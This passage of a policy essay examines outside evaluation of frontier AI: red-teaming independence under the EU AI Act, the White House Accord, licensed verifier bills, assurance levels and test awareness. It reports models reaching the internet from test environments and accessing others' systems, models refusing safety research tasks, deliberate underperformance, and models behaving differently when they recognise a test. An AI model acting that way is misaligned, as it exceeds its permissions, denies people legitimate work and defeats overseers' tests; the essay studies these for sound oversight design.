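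The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating these models, so some of them probably helped shape the criteria for scoring their own organisations, which is hard to avoid in a small field. If the AI Office added the scores together, a highly skilled firm could also do well even if it earned most of its income from one developer. A simple list of conditions would not have this problem, and setting a minimum score for each criterion would prevent it.

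Researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, had proposed a different way of protecting independence soon after the EU adopted the Act. ZEW's *AI Act: ZEW Calls for External Safety Evaluations through Red Teaming* divides an exercise into four roles, each for a separate entity:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Organiser | Runs the evaluation |
| Red team | Tries to make the model misbehave |
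| Validator | Decides whether the red team has found unwanted behaviour |
| Developer | Builds the model and pays for the evaluation |

An independent validator would change the practice at OpenAI, whose own staff score what its outside experts find.

Under ZEW's proposal, the evaluation costs less when the red team finds fewer cases of unwanted behaviour, so the developer has a reason to test the model thoroughly beforehand. If the developer paid €5,000 for each confirmed failure, for example, a model with ten failures would cost €50,000 to evaluate and one with a hundred would cost €500,000. But a red team paid this way would earn more by collecting a hundred easy failures than by spending a month on one serious one. The organiser would have to pay more for severe failures and have a rule for near-duplicates. The developer would also have a financial reason to dispute every finding, which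 is another argument for a separate validator.

ZEW's researchers also criticise exercises without clear goals, because nobody can tell when testers have done enough. Their proposal makes red teaming more orderly, but none of its four roles includes deciding whether the model is safe enough to release, which a regulator could do.

The AI Office is also arranging its own tests. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Office has set up a group consisting of LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone. The group will deal with AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them or coordinate large cyberattacks, and it aims to standardise adversarial testing in this area. Capgemini will model the risks, develop tools and methods for checking compliance,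 and carry out assessments when the AI Office asks for them.

These testers work for the regulator, so a developer cannot choose the targets or withhold the report. LNE's measurement experience could also help with the comparisons between laboratories that red teaming lacks. But consultancies often work for or with technology companies, so the AI Office should apply its tests of financial independence to its own contractors. The group's remit covers cyber risks, so its work would not replace outside evaluation of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

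### The White House Accord

In the United States, the main commitment to outside assessment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

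Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
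- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The concern about hacking arose from actual incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. An evaluator who gives a capable model realistic tools can therefore cause the kind of harm the evaluation is meant to prevent, so outside evaluators need secure test environments as well as skill.

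The Accord's external assessment covers the company's controls. An auditor could confirm that a filter, an alarm and an escalation procedure all operate as the company intended without asking whether they are strong enough. A red team is well suited to testing their strength because it tries to get past them. The Accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator, so one company could meet its commitment by hiring an accounting firm to read its records and another by hiring a red team.

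In December, government officials met with the companies and agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the following schedule, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for the technical controls |
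| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the board's independent committee for a compliance review |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors will check against are due. This could be useful if the auditors point out gaps, but anyone who helps write the standards will find it harder to judge them independently later. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table without an outsider having tested anything.

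Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a control, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers might take that report as an endorsement of the whole system.

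Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai also wants reports to list what the assessor left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor's commentary, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, since rules of this kind favour established audit firms. Their criticism of the Accord is still right, because the two-page document addresses none of these questions, which ISO/IEC 17065 and the AI Act's rules for notified bodies cover at length.

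### Proposals to license independent verifiers

Legislators have proposed filling this gap with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check frontier models or their developers under a government licence. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes how this would work. The government would set standards for the results it wants, competing licensed IVOs would check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that opt in would gain a trusted mark and more legal certainty.

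The proposals had reached different stages by the dates shown:

| Measure | Outside assessment | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal) | Audits of large developers twice a year by licensed IVOs | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026; not law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third-party audits | Passed by the legislature by June 2026 |
| New York A. 11636 | Accredited verifiers, with rules on their access to developers | Bill |
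| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Safety standards for independent third-party assessments | Bills, which their sponsors were amending in June 2026 |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Audits of AI tools that employers use to choose staff | Law, passed in 2021 |

The Illinois legislature has passed a bill that now awaits the governor's decision. IAPP's *A view from DC* says that independent audits are the main difference between this bill and the earlier California and New York laws on frontier models, and that the federal draft would greatly expand the idea. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) confirms that verifiers would need a licence under that draft.

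The federal draft would also give IVOs a liability shield. The shield might persuade more firms to enter the market, since missing one danger in a frontier model could lead to enormous claims. But it would also weaken the threat of damages, which Winau and colleagues thought would make notified bodies more thorough. If developers pay a verifier and injured people can't sue it, the risk of losing its licence would have to keep it thorough instead. That works only if the licensing authority checks the verifier's work and is willing to revoke the licence.

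California's SB 813 also offered developers an incentive. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described an earlier version that would give companies some legal immunity if they submitted to voluntary testing panels and proved that they met safety standards. A court might then have to give weight to the panel's judgement, so a weak assessment could be worse than none for somebody the model had harmed. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the two California bills later agreed to make them work together.

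The proposals also differ on what the verifier would check. The New York bill would have verifiers assess whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, defines such a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. If the developer writes the framework and the verifier checks only compliance with it, the developer sets the standard it is judged by. A careless company with an easy framework could then pass while a cautious company with a demanding one failed.

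The New York bill is stronger on independence. It would let the state revoke a verifier's accreditation and stop its employees from taking jobs at a frontier developer for a period after they leave. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to judge its model leniently.

Fathom argues that independent verification organizations (IVOs) should test the models themselves with their own tools, which it compares to crash-testing a car. Red teaming would then be part of a formal assessment with requirements and a decision. Even an excellent test can do little if the people who receive the result have no power to stop a release, and Fathom compares how three proposals would handle a dangerous result. The federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene, a framework from Anthropic would let the government block or deter deployment, and OpenAI's blueprint would give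 the government an advisory role.

A 2021 New York City law requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, so an employer that gives its recruiters enough discretion may conclude that it needs no audit. The audit must compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but need not cover age or disability.

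An auditor could do every calculation correctly and still miss that a tool rejects nearly all older applicants if the audit doesn't cover age. Similarly, an independent verification organization (IVO) could miss risks in a developer's more powerful internal model if it only has permission to test the public chatbot. Widening the scope is not enough if nobody knows how to measure the added risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

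### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from three weeks of testing to several years of supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each adding to the one before it, so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
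| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an ordinary software interface, chains of thought, filters on or off, some company documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red teaming, document review, interviews with key staff | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Some access to the models' internals, samples of logs, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Extensive red teaming, repetition of some company tests, checks for deliberate underperformance | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
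| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, short-notice access to sites | Hardware checks, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections, attacks on the verification system itself | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

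The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for companies that train frontier models, so secrecy and staff time are probably bigger obstacles than cost.

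A short red-team exercise supplies part of the evidence for AAL-1. An outside firm that only attacks a model through its normal interface for two weeks does not reach even that level, because it has not reviewed the company's documents or interviewed its staff. AAL-1 auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 assessment an audit.

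In their example, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is a reasonable way to report a clean red-team result because it states how long the search lasted and what access the testers had. The auditor could still have missed abilities that take more skill to bring out, or another model that the company did not mention.

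An AAL-2 auditor would check that the public is using the same model the auditor examined. TÜV Rheinland never made the equivalent check on PIP's implants. An AAL-2 auditor would still assume that the developer isn't trying to deceive it. Auditors would expect to detect most concealment only at AAL-3, where somebody other than the developer would have to pay them.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

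- The auditor examines the best-known model while an internal one is more dangerous.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous when the company combines them.
- The public interface is secure, but thieves can steal the model from the company's computers and run it without safeguards.

Even an excellent red team that attacks one product through its public interface is exposed to all four. More attempts would not help, because the missing information is elsewhere in the company.

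Practice was well below these levels in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users get, and that companies sometimes did not name them. Assessments were usually one-off, although developers kept updating their systems. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument and evidence, which is closer to the review step of conformity assessment than to red teaming.

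The framework's many contributors include staff of METR, AIUC and other organisations that might do this work, so it is partly a proposal for their own industry. The contributors acknowledge, as one of its main weaknesses, that frontier auditors would find it hard to avoid depending on a few large clients, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Financial auditors with that kind of dependence failed badly in cases such as Enron. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for a body to oversee the auditors, with standards that the government approves and the power to revoke accreditation.

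### When a model can tell a test from real use

Even when evaluators have full access, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Car crash tests don't have this problem. A language model may respond to clues such as an implausible story, an oddly tidy set of files or a request that resembles a well-known benchmark by choosing the safer action.

A public tester can openly state the limits of its conclusions. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage in a simulation of that work, but two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused safety research tasks.

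The early version of Opus 4.5 volunteered less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test. But when the testers asked directly, both models could distinguish test scenarios from real use, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. The institute lists this awareness and the range of scenarios it covered as limits of its results. It confirmed no sabotage in these scenarios, which does not establish that the models would never sabotage research.

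A model's awareness that it is being tested can weaken a clean result. By Kaur's rule, 300 independent tests without a failure put the true failure rate below about 1%. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 provide information about its behaviour in real use, and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the result provides no bound. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it.

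If a model gives harmful help even though it recognises a test, the failure is still real. Test awareness is more of a problem for clean results, which are the ones a developer would offer in place of an assessment. Access to the chain of thought can help because the model may write there that it suspects a test, though it may also suspect one without writing it down. An auditor with continuous access could get stronger evidence by comparing test results with records of real use.

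The same weakness would affect a notified body or an AAL-2 auditor that relied on the same tests. Such an assessor could at least examine other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model, what incidents it has recorded and how it would contain a failure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn about those matters partly from a developer's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised the question of what employees may tell them. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (Associated Press, October 2026). The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

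The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

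The public accounts do not show who is right. Developers have good reason to control sensitive information, because a leak could help someone steal their models or defeat the safeguards. But evaluators need employees who can explain where the official documents are incomplete or wrong. If employees think they might lose their jobs for answering frankly, interviews will add little to those documents.

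A written agreement made before the evaluation could reduce such disputes. Brundage and colleagues propose that access agreements specify what auditors may examine and how they may use it, and provide for independent mediation of disagreements. They also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers at the highest levels of assurance. These channels are needed at lower levels too, because even an AAL-1 evaluator interviews staff. The Accord's signatories could include these terms in the contracts they have promised to sign by 31 December.
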